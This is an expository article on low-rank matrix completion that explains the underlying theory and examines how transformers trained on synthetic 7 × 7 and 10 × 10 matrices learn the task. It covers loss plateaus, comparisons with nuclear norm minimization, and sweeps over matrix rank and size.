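# Testing whether transformers learn low-rank matrix completion by varying matrix rank and size

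## The matrix completion problem and what varying rank and size can show

Low-rank matrix completion is the problem of filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers, on the assumption that a few underlying factors produced the whole table. In film recommendation, the standard example, the rows are customers and the columns are films. Most customers have rated only a few films, and the company wants to predict the other ratings. If a handful of factors determine taste, the existing ratings may be enough. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, proved that a fairly simple method recovers most such tables exactly from what looks like far too little data. Li, Bruch and Tenbrinck (2026), in *Hybrid Methods for Robust Tabular Data Imputation*, use a descendant of that method to fill gaps in metabolomics measurements.

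The problem has also become a test bed for transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained one to complete 7 × 7 tables. The network learned some procedure from examples, but that procedure is encoded in its weights and is hard to read from them. One way to identify it is to vary the size of the tables, or the number of factors behind them, and see where errors start, because different procedures fail at different sizes or numbers of factors.

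### Rank and a missing corner

A matrix is a rectangular array of numbers. Its rank is the largest number of independent rows, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. Counting columns gives the same number. In a rank-1 matrix, every row is a multiple of a single row, so the entry in row i and column j is the product u_i × v_j of one number for the row and one for the column. An n × n matrix of rank r is a sum of r rank-1 matrices, or equivalently the product of an n × r matrix and an r × n matrix.

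In a 2 × 2 matrix of rank 1, let the top row be a, b and the bottom row start with c, with the last entry missing. If a is not zero, the bottom row must be c/a times the top row, so the missing entry is bc/a. For example, if a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, the missing entry is 6. If a is zero, the missing entry could be anything. Real numbers drawn from a continuous distribution have probability zero of being exactly zero, so theorists prove their results for "almost every" matrix. The exception matters when the numbers are rounded, because rounding can turn small entries into zeros.

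For larger rank-1 matrices, the same trick can be repeated along a chain of visible entries. The matrix can be drawn as a graph with a dot for every row and every column, and a line between a row and a column wherever their entry is visible. The visible entries fix a missing one exactly when a path joins its row to its column. *Obtaining error-minimizing estimates and universal entry-wise error bounds for low-rank matrix completion* (2013) turns this rule into an explicit reconstruction. In the 2 × 2 case, the path runs from row 2 to column 1 to row 1 to column 2, so the missing entry is c divided by a and multiplied by b. One missing entry can therefore have a definite value while another in the same matrix is completely free. *The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2012) proves that the graph still determines which entries have a definite value above rank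 1, but there is no such easy rule for reading them off the graph.

### How many visible entries are enough

An n × n matrix of rank r can be written as the product of two factors that together hold 2nr numbers. Multiplying one factor by any invertible r × r matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, so r² of those numbers are redundant and r(2n − r) free parameters remain. A 7 × 7 matrix of rank 2 has 24. If each entry has a 0.3 chance of being hidden (the masking rate), about 34 of the 49 entries stay visible. Candès and Tao (2009) point out in *The Power of Convex Relaxation* that when there are fewer visible entries than free parameters, infinitely many matrices of rank r or less can fit, whichever entries are visible.

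Recovery depends on where the 34 entries are, as well as on their outnumbering the 24 unknowns. *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak, 2015) starts from the observation that a row or column with fewer than r visible entries cannot be recovered. Even if every other row is known, the sparse row is a mixture of r basic rows in r unknown proportions, and each visible entry supplies one equation. At rank 2, a row with one visible entry has two unknowns and one equation. A row with exactly r visible entries can be recovered, but only if the other rows determine the basic rows, because it doesn't help find them.

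The table gives the count and the approximate share of random masks with at least one row or column too sparse to recover, at a masking rate of 0.3.

| Size | Rank | Free parameters | Visible entries (average) | Masks with a row or column too sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 1 | 13 | 34 | 0.3% |
| 7 × 7 | 2 | 24 | 34 | 5% |
| 7 × 7 | 3 | 33 | 34 | 30% |
| 7 × 7 | 4 | 40 | 34 | most |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | 36 | 70 | 0.3% |
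| 10 × 10 | 3 | 51 | 70 | 3% |

Even at rank 2, then, about one 7 × 7 mask in twenty contains entries that no method could get right. We can't tell from a small but persistent average error alone whether a network is slightly wrong on every mask, or right on nineteen and very wrong on the twentieth.

A partly hidden matrix is uniquely completable when only one matrix of the given rank fits its visible entries. Otherwise, it may have infinitely many completions, or more than one but finitely many. *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* (Singer and Cucuringu, 2009) illustrates these cases with a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix of rank 2 whose rows are (1, 2, 3), (2, 5, 8) and (3, 8, 13). The rank condition requires the determinant to be zero. If only the 13 is hidden, this condition determines it. If the 3 is hidden in both of its places, the condition becomes a quadratic equation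 with two solutions, 3 and 3.4. If the 5 and the 13 are both hidden, the condition gives one equation in two unknowns, so infinitely many pairs fit.

Singer and Cucuringu also give a practical test for a mask of any shape. It generates random factors of the right rank and checks whether they can be changed slightly without changing any visible entry, ignoring the r² independent changes that leave the whole matrix the same. If they can't, the mask allows only finitely many completions, and a second check of the same kind determines whether there is only one. Random factors are enough because almost all matrices of a given rank behave alike under a given mask. The test takes very little computation at 7 × 7, so an experimenter can identify the solvable masks before scoring anything.

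For large matrices with randomly placed visible entries, Candès and Tao put the requirement on the order of nr log n entries instead of nr, mostly because random sampling needs extra entries to cover every row. This result describes a growth rate with unspecified constants, so it is little help at n = 7.

### Candidate algorithms

The obvious method is to search for the lowest-rank matrix that agrees with the visible entries, but rank minimization is NP-hard, and Candès and Tao estimate that the known exact algorithms become impractical at around n = 10. A mask can therefore allow a unique answer that nobody can find in reasonable time. *Infinite families of graphs and stable completion of arbitrary matrices, Part I* (2025) still treats as unresolved which of the patterns completable in theory can be completed efficiently. In practice, people use substitutes for rank minimization.

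The classical method is nuclear norm minimization. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero. Among all matrices that agree with the visible entries, nuclear norm minimization picks the one whose singular values have the smallest sum, rather than the one with the lowest rank. This problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and the user doesn't have to supply the rank. Candès and Tao proved that the method succeeds with high probability once the number of visible entries reaches nr times a power of log n, as long as the information in the matrix is spread evenly. Some condition like this is necessary. Candès and Recht give the example of a matrix with a single 1 in one corner and zeros everywhere else. Even with 90% of the entries visible, the 1 is hidden one time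 in ten, and no method could then infer it from the zeros.

Nuclear norm minimization can fail on small matrices even when the answer is unique, as the 2 × 2 example shows. The square of a 2 × 2 matrix's nuclear norm is the sum of its squared entries plus twice the absolute value of its determinant. With 1, 2 and 3 visible and x missing, this is 14 + x² + 2|x − 6|, which is smallest at x = 1, but the only rank-1 completion is x = 6. If the top-left entry is 3 instead of 1, the correct answer is 2, and nuclear norm minimization returns it. In general, for positive entries, the method returns the smaller of bc/a and a.

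Alternating minimization writes the matrix as a product of two factors of a given rank. It holds one factor fixed while solving an ordinary least-squares problem for the other, then swaps them, and repeats. *Matrix Completion* (Panish and Villani, 2025), a survey, describes the method as fast and computationally light, but notes that it needs to know the rank and that a bad starting point can leave it in a poor local minimum. On the example with 1, 2 and 3 visible, starting with both column factors at 1, the estimate for the missing corner is 4 after one full round, 4.73 after two and 5.15 after three, slowly approaching 6. Stopping early therefore leaves a predictable error, which is relevant when testing whether a network with a fixed number of layers uses this method.

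The last candidate describes a target and leaves the steps open. Suppose that, given the visible entries, a missing entry x could still take several values, each with some probability. If you guess g, your expected squared error is

E[(x − g)²] = Var(x) + (E[x] − g)²,

where both the variance and the mean are taken given the visible entries. Your guess has no effect on the first term, and the second vanishes when g is the mean. So the best possible guess under squared error is the average of all the values x could have, weighted by their probability. This is the posterior mean. A network trained to reduce squared error on a fresh supply of random matrices is being pushed towards exactly this, because no other prediction has a lower expected loss. Whether training gets there is another matter.

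When the matrix is uniquely completable, only one matrix of the right rank fits the visible entries. That matrix has posterior probability 1, so the posterior mean equals the exact completion and the variance is zero. Rank minimization gives the same matrix, as does alternating minimization if it knows the rank and converges properly. A perfect score on these masks therefore cannot distinguish between these methods.

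Exact completion and the best guess under squared error give different answers when the completion is not unique. In the 3 × 3 example with solutions 3 and 3.4, if both are equally likely, the posterior mean is 3.2. Putting 3.2 into the matrix gives a determinant of 0.2, so the best guess under squared error has rank 3, even though the true matrix has rank 2. Exact completion would pick one of the two values and be wrong half the time. When a row is entirely hidden, the nuclear norm answer is zero along the whole row. The posterior mean is also zero there if positive and negative values are equally likely, so that case can't distinguish the two.

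The posterior mean equals the exact completion when the entries are exact, but only approximately when they are rounded. The approximation is poor when the completion formula bc/a divides by a small number. For example, if a is 0.01 after rounding to two decimals, its true value lies anywhere between 0.005 and 0.015, so the answer is uncertain by a factor of three. A good statistical estimator would account for this uncertainty, which the exact formula leaves out.

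### Enough about transformers

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. To feed it a matrix, you list the entries row by row, round each number to match a token, and put a special mask token wherever an entry is hidden. A 7 × 7 matrix becomes 49 tokens. The network converts each token to a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then adds a second vector, the position embedding, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. Without position embeddings, the network would have no information about which entries share a row. In a network like the one Gopalani and colleagues trained, these embeddings start out random, so the network has to learn the matrix's row and column structure during training.

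The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and their values along the way are called hidden states. Each layer has a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). For each position, an attention head computes weights over all positions and takes a weighted average of their information, so an entry can draw on, for example, the rest of its row or column. The MLP is a small ordinary neural network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network outputs one number per position. Only the attention heads move information between entries, so the network must use them to compute anything like bc/a.

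### What a sweep can and cannot settle

Researchers run these experiments on synthetic matrices, made by multiplying two random factors and hiding entries at random. The experimenter knows every hidden entry and sets the size, rank and masking rate. Panish and Villani also use a table of real film ratings, with 943 users and 1,682 films, where nobody knows all the entries and they had to choose the rank by trial and error on held-out ratings. With synthetic data, researchers can also generate fresh matrices at every training step, so the network cannot rely on memorized answers. It can still learn statistical patterns in the generated data, such as how large the entries tend to be, and the posterior mean makes full use of those patterns.

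A sweep varies one setting at a time. Each candidate algorithm implies an error for every combination of size, rank and masking rate, so you can compare the network's errors with those of each algorithm. Candès and Recht measured how often nuclear norm minimization recovers 40 × 40 and 50 × 50 matrices. They varied the rank and the number of visible entries, ran 50 random trials at each setting, and counted a trial as a success if the relative error was below 0.001. They plotted the success rate against the fraction of entries visible and the ratio of free parameters to visible entries. The plots for the two sizes were very similar, which suggests that the ratio matters much more than the size.

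Such a map can distinguish between algorithms only where they give different answers, which is a minority of its settings. At rank 1 with plenty of visible entries, every sensible method is close to perfect, so near-perfect results show only that the network can complete matrices. In the 2 × 2 example, exact completion and nuclear norm minimization both give 2 when the top-left entry is 3, and a network that outputs 2 might be doing either. When that entry is 1, they give 6 and 1 respectively, so a single output would be enough to tell them apart. On larger matrices, the most useful settings have slightly more visible entries than free parameters, because the answer is then often unique but nuclear norm minimization often misses it. With fewer visible entries, few masks have a unique completion, and methods have to be compared by the size of their errors. The posterior mean has the lowest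 average error of any method, so a network that comes close to it in these settings must have learned something about the distribution of the matrices as well as their rank.

Size is harder to interpret than rank, because changing the size also changes the difficulty. If the rank and the masking rate stay the same, the number of visible entries grows with n², but the number of free parameters grows only with n. In the table above, going from 7 × 7 to 10 × 10 at rank 3 cuts the share of masks with a hopeless row or column from about 30% to 3%. Panish and Villani saw this effect in their benchmark, where one solver got faster as the matrices grew. When they cut the number of visible entries to match the theoretical requirement at each size, runtimes increased with size. A size sweep on a transformer needs the same correction, because otherwise the error might fall only because the problems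 got easier.

"Sweep" can also refer to two different experiments. A training sweep trains a new network for each rank or size, while a test sweep trains one network and then tests it on ranks or sizes that were not in its training data. The training sweep shows what this kind of network can learn at each setting, but the rank-1 and rank-3 networks may have learned different algorithms, and a failure may only mean that training was too short or the network too small. The test sweep holds the algorithm fixed, which is usually preferable, and it can expose a built-in rank. For example, alternating minimization set to rank 2 cannot reproduce a rank-3 matrix however many entries it is given, whereas nuclear norm minimization has no rank setting. The posterior mean is a less helpful benchmark for a test sweep. If a network is trained only on rank-2 matrices, the posterior mean for that training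 distribution doesn't predict its output on rank-3 matrices, because training never rewarded any particular behavior on them.

Varying matrix size at test time also has a technical problem. A network trained on 7 × 7 matrices has learned that the eighth token starts the second row, but in a matrix with eight columns, that token ends the first row. If errors rise sharply, the most likely cause is the position embeddings, and the completion method itself may still be general.

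Even if the network's outputs match one candidate everywhere, including where the others fail, that doesn't show how the network computes them. Nuclear norm minimization, for instance, defines an answer that can be computed in several ways. Candès and Recht used a general-purpose solver for semidefinite programs. Panish and Villani also use singular value thresholding, which repeatedly shrinks the singular values and corrects the visible entries. The two methods give practically the same matrix when run to convergence with suitable settings, but their steps are completely different. No sweep over rank or size will separate them, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network.

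## A BERT network trained on 7 × 7 matrices of rank 2

Gopalani and colleagues trained a small BERT, a type of transformer designed to fill in masked words in text. Each position in the input can use information from every other position. The network has four layers with eight attention heads each. Matrix completion resembles BERT's usual task, with numbers in place of words.

To make a training matrix, they fill two 7 × 2 matrices, U and V, with random numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, and compute X = UVᵀ. Each entry is a sum of two products,

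X_ij = U_i1 V_j1 + U_i2 V_j2,

so it lies between −2 and 2, and the matrix has rank 2. They round the entries to two decimals and hide each one with probability 0.3. The vocabulary has one token for every hundredth between −10 and 10, about 2,000 in all, plus the mask token. When training starts, the token for 0.43 has no more in common with the token for 0.44 than with any other, so the network also has to learn that its tokens are points on a line.

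Training runs for 50,000 steps, each on 256 new matrices, for a total of 12.8 million matrices. The loss is the mean squared error over all 49 entries, including the visible ones, so the network has to reproduce about 34 numbers that are in its input and work out about 15 that aren't. Gopalani and colleagues track the errors on these two groups separately.

### The plateau and the drop

The error on visible entries is below 0.001 by step 1,000. The error on masked entries stays at about 0.22 for thousands of steps, then falls abruptly near step 15,000, although nothing in the training procedure changes at that point. By the end of training, it is about 0.013. Since masked entries make up 30% of the matrix and the visible ones contribute almost nothing, the overall error is about 0.004. The drop also appears when the factors follow a normal distribution.

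On the plateau, the network does no better than guessing 0 for every masked entry. Each entry of X is the sum of two products of independent numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each number has mean 0 and variance 1/3, so each product has mean 0 and variance 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and each entry of X has mean 0 and variance 2/9, or about 0.222. That variance is the expected squared error of guessing 0, the best constant guess. At step 4,000, the measured error on masked entries was 0.2236, averaged over 256 matrices.

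At step 4,000, the network was filling masked positions with numbers typically within 0.02 of zero (their mean square was 0.0003). Gopalani and colleagues illustrate the change with a 3 × 3 matrix of rank 1 whose rows are (1, ?, 3), (1, −2, ?) and (−2, 4, ?). Before the drop, the network would fill all three gaps with 0, and after it, with the correct values of −2, 3 and −6.

The same arithmetic gives r/9 for rank-r matrices made this way. If a network in a training sweep is trained on rank-4 matrices and ends with a masked error of 0.44, about 4/9, it has learned nothing about completion, possibly because training stopped before the error dropped.

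### Testing for copying

Gopalani and colleagues call this early stage the copying phase. To test this description, they replaced the mask tokens with the token for a number. When they used 0.44, the network at step 4,000 returned about 0.44 at those positions, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. The result was almost the same for −0.24. They repeated the test on matrices whose 49 entries were independent random numbers between −1 and 1. These matrices almost always have full rank, so the network has no low-rank structure to use, but the errors hardly changed.

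The second result shows that copying doesn't depend on the input having low rank. The replacement test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that completes matrices might well return 0.44 too. Such a network also has to reproduce visible entries, and once 0.44 replaces the mask token, nothing marks that position as a gap. The zeros at real mask tokens are better evidence. So is the masked error, which stayed at 0.2236 when every attention head was forced to weight all positions equally. If the network isn't using its attention patterns, it can't be combining particular entries to fill a gap.

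Copying also keeps improving while the masked error stays flat, with the error on visible entries falling from about 0.0009 at step 1,000 to 0.00003 at step 14,000. Before the drop, the token embeddings' main directions of variation, which correspond to the sign and size of the numbers, are already close to their final arrangement. Gopalani and colleagues point out that learning to convert tokens into numbers and back is enough for copying, and that the network needs to learn this before it can calculate anything.

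### Why the drop comes late

BERT can copy a visible entry without using other positions, because the entry's token is already at the position where the network must output it. Filling in a missing entry requires attention to other positions. If BERT is slow to learn attention, it will learn to copy visible entries before it learns to fill in missing ones.

Gopalani and colleagues also trained a two-layer GPT, a transformer that processes a sequence from left to right, and its behavior fits this account. It receives the masked matrix and must then output the full matrix one token at a time. Even copying requires attention in this network, because the entry to be copied is about fifty tokens back, and the sudden drop came when the network learned to copy. It never predicted the missing entries as accurately as BERT did.

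They also took the trained BERT, reset one component at a time to random values and retrained it while keeping the others fixed. The MLPs and the token embeddings recovered without a plateau. The attention layers and the position embeddings each went through a plateau and a drop. For the position embeddings, the drop came just before step 40,000, although the whole network had needed only about 15,000 steps from scratch. The time a component takes to train alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it contributes to the delay in normal training. Attention layers that have already adapted to one set of position embeddings may make it harder to learn a new set.

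*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studies the delay in networks small enough to follow closely. The main example is a network with one layer and one attention head. Its input is 16 numbers, and it must output the first number followed by the sum of each neighboring pair, modulo 17. For an input that starts 3, 5, 16, the output starts 3, 8, 4. The correct attention pattern is known in advance because each output depends on one or two particular inputs.

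During the plateau, this network already gets the first output right, which only requires copying. The remaining outputs mostly repeat a single number. The share of outputs equal to the next one rises to about 0.8 within the first 50 steps, and the hidden states at different output positions become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means exactly the same direction). Neither effect is present before training. Networks trained on other tasks learned different partial solutions. One learning to add multi-digit numbers first got the leading digit, which is the final carry, and one learning to rearrange a sequence produced the right items in the wrong order.

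Attention changes during this period even though the loss is flat. Gopalani and Hu measured what fraction of the total attention weight, ignoring signs, falls on the correct positions. This fraction rises gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, starting well before the loss drops. To test whether attention causes the delay, they multiplied the attention values at the correct positions by 10 from the start of training. The network converged sooner, and the peak cosine similarity was about 0.6. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau. The plateau disappeared when they started training with the finished attention pattern in place and only the later layers left to learn. Supplying the finished MLP or embeddings instead made little difference.

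These interventions make a good case that slow attention learning causes the plateau, at least in a one-layer network. Gopalani and Hu acknowledge that why attention is slow to learn remains an open question. Their tasks don't include matrix completion, and the network's behavior is only partly similar to BERT's. Identical outputs at all masked positions make sense for BERT, because zero is the best guess when there is no information about an entry. In the sum task, all 17 possible answers are almost equally likely, so a lack of information can't explain why the network repeats one of them. Gopalani and Hu suspect that repetitive sequences are easier to learn. When they trained a network to output the first input number 16 times, the loss had no visible plateau.

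The researchers found similar behavior in real language models from the Pythia and OLMo-2 families, whose developers published copies saved during training. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between hidden states started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600.

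### Comparison with nuclear norm minimization

After the drop, the network completes matrices fairly well. To test whether it uses the classical method, nuclear norm minimization, Gopalani and colleagues compared the two at several masking rates, having trained BERT only at 0.3. BERT's error was lower, and its completed matrices had a larger nuclear norm.

They also tried a regularized version of nuclear norm minimization, which minimizes the squared error on the visible entries plus λ times the nuclear norm, so it doesn't have to match those entries exactly. For λ between 0.0005 and 0.005, its error on masked entries was between 0.040 and 0.044. BERT's was between 0.012 and 0.016, depending on the batch of test matrices. Compared with filling the masked entries with zeros, nuclear norm minimization removes about 82% of the error and BERT about 94%.

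Among matrices that fit the visible entries, the classical method picks the one with the smallest nuclear norm. Whenever it picks the wrong matrix, the true one has a norm at least as large, and usually larger. A more accurate completion should therefore tend to have a larger norm, so the larger norm of BERT's completions is not a defect.

The outputs differ so much that the network can't be computing the nuclear norm solution by any method. BERT might be running something like alternating minimization, approximating the posterior mean, or doing something that has no name yet, and the comparison gives no evidence for one of these over another. Gopalani and colleagues leave the question to future work.

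Beating nuclear norm minimization is also less impressive here than on large matrices, because the classical guarantee for that method does not apply to 7 × 7 matrices of rank 2. According to Panish and Villani, the guarantee requires the number of visible entries to exceed a constant times rn log² n. For n = 7 and r = 2, this comes to about 53 even with the constant set to 1, and the matrix has only 49 entries.

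Nuclear norm minimization also has less information than BERT, because it isn't given the rank, whereas BERT trained on 12.8 million matrices that all had rank 2. A fairer comparison would be with a method that takes the rank as an input, such as alternating minimization. Panish and Villani start it from a rank-r approximation of the masked matrix, which reduces the risk of ending in a bad local minimum. *Matrix Completion With Noise* (2009) describes another such method, which sets rows and columns with too few visible entries to zero and then keeps only the r largest singular values. If BERT only matched methods like these, its advantage over nuclear norm minimization would amount to having learned the rank.

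BERT can also learn how the factors are distributed, and only the posterior mean makes full use of that information. The posterior mean has no simple formula here, but one could approximate it by sampling many pairs of factors that reproduce the visible entries to within rounding and averaging the resulting matrices. The gap between BERT and this benchmark would show how much the network has left to learn. Rows with a single visible entry would be especially informative, because they have infinitely many completions. Alternating minimization would return one of them, depending on its starting point, while the posterior mean averages over them. Gopalani and colleagues report neither comparison.

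They tested the trained network on other distributions, and one result hints that the distribution matters. When the factors came from a Laplace distribution with scale 0.25, which is sharply peaked at zero, the overall error was about 0.002. They describe this as similar to the 0.004 on the training distribution. But these matrices have much smaller entries, and filling the missing ones with zeros would give an error of about 0.009. The network's error is about 21% of that, compared with 6% on the training distribution. For an exact completion formula, this percentage should barely change, because halving every visible entry halves the formula's answer. Rounding affects small numbers more, which could account for some of the difference.

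### How much of the remaining error is unavoidable

Some of BERT's error of about 0.014 on masked entries must be unavoidable, because about 5% of the masks leave a row or column with fewer than two visible entries.

To see how much these can contribute, take a single row of seven entries. It has no visible entry with probability 0.3⁷ ≈ 0.0002, and exactly one with probability 7 × 0.7 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0036. In the first case seven entries are beyond recovery, and in the second case six. With seven rows and seven columns, the average number per matrix is

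14 × (7 × 0.0002 + 6 × 0.0036) ≈ 0.32,

out of 14.7 masked entries, or 2.2%. If the network could do no better than zero on all of them, they would add 0.022 × 0.222 ≈ 0.005 to the masked error. That is an upper limit. A single visible entry still removes roughly half of the uncertainty about its row, so the real contribution is probably nearer 0.003.

Other masks fail to determine the matrix even though every row and column has at least two visible entries. *Low-Rank Matrix Completion Theory via Plücker Coordinates* (Tsakiris, 2020) gives a pattern for 6 × 5 matrices of rank 2 with 18 visible entries, exactly the number of free parameters. Computer algebra shows that this pattern has a unique completion. Hiding any one of the 18 entries leaves infinitely many completions, and for some choices of that entry, every row and column still has at least two visible.

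The most common case of this kind on a 7 × 7 matrix is probably a row and a column that have two visible entries each and share one of them. Even if the rest of the matrix is known, the row and column each have two unknown proportions, and only three visible entries to determine all four. About 0.4% of masks contain such a pair, which adds at most 0.0005 to the error. Fewer than one in a thousand masks have under 24 visible entries in total.

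Together these cases explain at most about 0.006 of the 0.014 error, so more than half of it has another source. Rounding moves each visible entry by at most 0.005, which matters only where the completion divides by a small number. The most likely explanation is that the network's method is approximate.

Two observations complicate this. First, the masked error varied from 0.0117 to 0.016 between test batches. If the errors were spread evenly over matrices and each batch had about 256 matrices, the averages should agree to within a few percent, so a minority of hard matrices probably accounts for much of the total error. Second, when Gopalani and colleagues increased the number of layers from 4 to 12, the final error fell only slightly. The network may be closer to the limit than the arithmetic suggests, or extra layers may not help with whatever causes the remaining error. Scoring the uniquely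 completable masks separately, using the check that Singer and Cucuringu proposed, would distinguish between these explanations, but the published errors are averages over all masks.

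## What happened when the rank and size of the matrices were changed

The network trained on 7 × 7 matrices of rank 2 covers one combination of size and rank. In the appendices to their paper, Gopalani and colleagues train new networks on other ranks and sizes. They also test the already trained rank-2 network on matrices unlike its training data.

### Training on ranks 1 to 4

For the main rank sweep, they trained a bigger BERT, with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 10 × 10 matrices, using a separate network for each rank. At ranks 1, 2 and 3, the loss fell abruptly, as it had at 7 × 7, and the higher the rank, the later the drop came. The final losses roughly fit the formula

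L ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 10^r,

so each step up in rank multiplied the loss by ten. The formula predicts 0.02 at rank 4. Gopalani and colleagues report that the network did fail to reach a low error there, though they don't give its loss.

Matrix completion itself gets harder as rank rises, by a factor similar to the drop in the network's performance, so the drop doesn't necessarily show that the network handles higher ranks poorly. The paper doesn't restate the masking rate for this experiment, but if it was 0.3, as for the 7 × 7 network, about 70 of the 100 entries were visible at every rank. The number of free parameters, r(2n − r) for an n × n matrix of rank r, rose from 19 at rank 1 to 64 at rank 4.

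| Rank | Free parameters | Entry variance (r/9) | Loss from filling gaps with zeros | Unavoidable loss (estimate) | Network's loss (from the formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.11 | 0.033 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 36 | 0.22 | 0.067 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 51 | 0.33 | 0.100 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 64 | 0.44 | 0.133 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻² |

Part of the unavoidable loss comes from rounding all entries to two decimals, including the hidden ones that the network must predict. Rounding adds an average squared error of 0.01²/12, or about 8 × 10⁻⁶, to each hidden entry, and the visible entries are too coarse to show whether a hidden entry was rounded up or down. Since only 30% of the entries are hidden, rounding them adds about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to the loss, an amount that matters only at rank 1.

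The rest comes from rows and columns with fewer than r visible entries. If a row has k of them, r − k of its proportions remain unknown, and each unknown proportion adds about 1/9 to the expected squared error of every missing entry in that row. At rank 3, most of the damage comes from rows and columns with exactly two visible entries. Each of the 20 rows and columns has a 0.00145 chance of being like this, and its eight missing entries then cost about 1/9 each. Spread over 100 entries, that comes to

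20 × 0.00145 × 8/9 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.00026.

At ranks 1 to 3, the network's loss is about five to seven times the estimated unavoidable loss. The ratio is also about five for the original 7 × 7 network, which has a loss of 0.004 against an estimate of 0.0008. At rank 4 the ratio is ten, but the estimate there is too low because about 8% of the masks leave fewer than 64 visible entries, and the estimate counts only those that also have a sparse row or column.

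Most of the tenfold growth therefore comes from the problem itself. A method with the same slight inaccuracy at every rank would probably show similar growth, because borderline cases also become more common as the rank rises. A row or column with exactly r visible entries is borderline at rank r. It has just enough equations to determine its missing entries, so small errors do the most harm there. A 10 × 10 matrix has on average 0.003 such rows and columns at rank 1, 0.03 at rank 2, 0.18 at rank 3 and 0.74 at rank 4.

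The network also has more work to do at higher ranks. Suppose that a missing entry x has r visible entries in its row, collected in a list c, and r visible entries in its column, collected in a list b. If the r × r block A where their columns and rows cross is visible too, then

x = c A⁻¹ b.

At rank 1, the formula is bc/a. At rank r, it combines r² + 2r visible entries, which is 3 at rank 1, 8 at rank 2 and 24 at rank 4, and it requires inverting a larger block as the rank grows. The later drops are evidence that this extra computation matters. Almost every mask is solvable at ranks 1 and 2, so missing information can hardly explain why the rank-2 network took longer to learn.

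The sweep therefore changes two things at once, and either could have caused the failure at rank 4. The phrase "failed to reach a low error" also fits two different outcomes. Training may have stopped before the rank-4 network's loss dropped, since the drop comes later at each higher rank, and the loss would then have stayed at about 0.133. Or the loss may have been about 0.02, which would mean the network had learned to complete matrices, but inaccurately.

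A larger matrix would be a better test of rank 4. A 15 × 15 matrix of rank 4 has 104 free parameters and about 158 visible entries, and only 0.3% of masks leave a row or column with too few visible entries to recover, compared with 19% at 10 × 10. If a network did well on these matrices, rank 4 itself would not be the obstacle. Gopalani and colleagues ran a 12-layer network on matrices of this size and rank, and published its attention patterns but not its error.

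There is one hint of this in the published numbers. The network for 7 × 7 matrices of rank 2 and the network for 10 × 10 matrices of rank 3 have almost the same ratio of free parameters to visible entries, 0.70 and 0.73. The rank-3 network did better, leaving about 2% of the error that predicting zeros would give, compared with 6% for the rank-2 network. The rank-3 network was also deeper, although extra depth made little difference when the researchers tried it on 7 × 7 matrices.

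### Changing the network

Even on the original task of completing 7 × 7 matrices of rank 2, a network with hidden states of 64 numbers was too small to be accurate. Gopalani and colleagues also tried 128, 256, 768 and 1,024 numbers, keeping the inner layer of each MLP four times as wide as the hidden state. The network with 128 did worse than the wider ones. Some minimum width is to be expected, because each hidden state has to store an entry's position, its value and whatever the attention heads have collected from other entries.

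This matters for the rank sweep because the minimum may rise with the rank, and the researchers varied the width only at rank 2. If widening the network at rank 4 lowered the error, that would show the narrower network was too small. Otherwise, the masks would be the more likely cause.

Depth had less effect. Going from four layers to six made the sudden drop come earlier, but going to eight or twelve changed little, and the final error barely moved. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the network runs an iterative method with about one round per layer. Alternating minimization was still well short of the answer after three rounds in the 2 × 2 example, so if BERT worked like that, 12 layers should clearly beat 4. But nothing in training forces a network to use every layer for another round, and a faster iterative method could finish within four. The result is therefore evidence mainly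 against a slow iteration that uses all available layers.

A 12-layer network with a single attention head per layer reached a loss of about 0.004, the same as the 4-layer network with eight heads per layer. The task therefore doesn't need many heads per layer, as long as there are enough layers to apply heads one after another.

### Three sizes in one network

Only one experiment trained on several matrix sizes together. Each step used 256 rank-1 matrices of a single size, chosen at random from 5 × 5, 7 × 7 and 9 × 9. Gopalani and colleagues plot the test error for each size separately but don't state the final values.

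Even a perfect method would have different errors at these sizes. A rank-1 5 × 5 matrix has 9 free parameters and an average of 17.5 visible entries, while a 9 × 9 matrix has 17 and 57. A completely hidden row or column, which makes a rank-1 matrix impossible to recover fully, occurs in about 2.4% of the small matrices and 0.035% of the large ones. The loss from these cases alone is about 5 × 10⁻⁴ at 5 × 5 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 9 × 9, a difference of more than a hundredfold. A lower final error on the larger matrices would therefore not be evidence that the network processes them more easily.

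The mixture poses a difficulty because nothing in the input marks where a row ends. The sixth token starts the second row of a 5 × 5 matrix but belongs to the first row of a 7 × 7 or 9 × 9 matrix. To complete all three sizes, the network has to use the length of the sequence (25, 49 or 81 tokens) to work out which entries share a row or column. That would be a more flexible skill than the original network needed. But all three sizes were in the training data, so completing them wouldn't show that the network had learned a rule for any size. A matrix of a new size, such as 8 × 8, would test whether it had.

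### Giving the rank-2 network other ranks

Gopalani and colleagues tested BERT, which they had trained on rank-2 matrices, on 7 × 7 matrices of ranks 1 to 6 and compared it with nuclear norm minimization. The two methods had similar errors outside the training range, whereas at rank 2 BERT's loss had been about a third of that of nuclear norm minimization.

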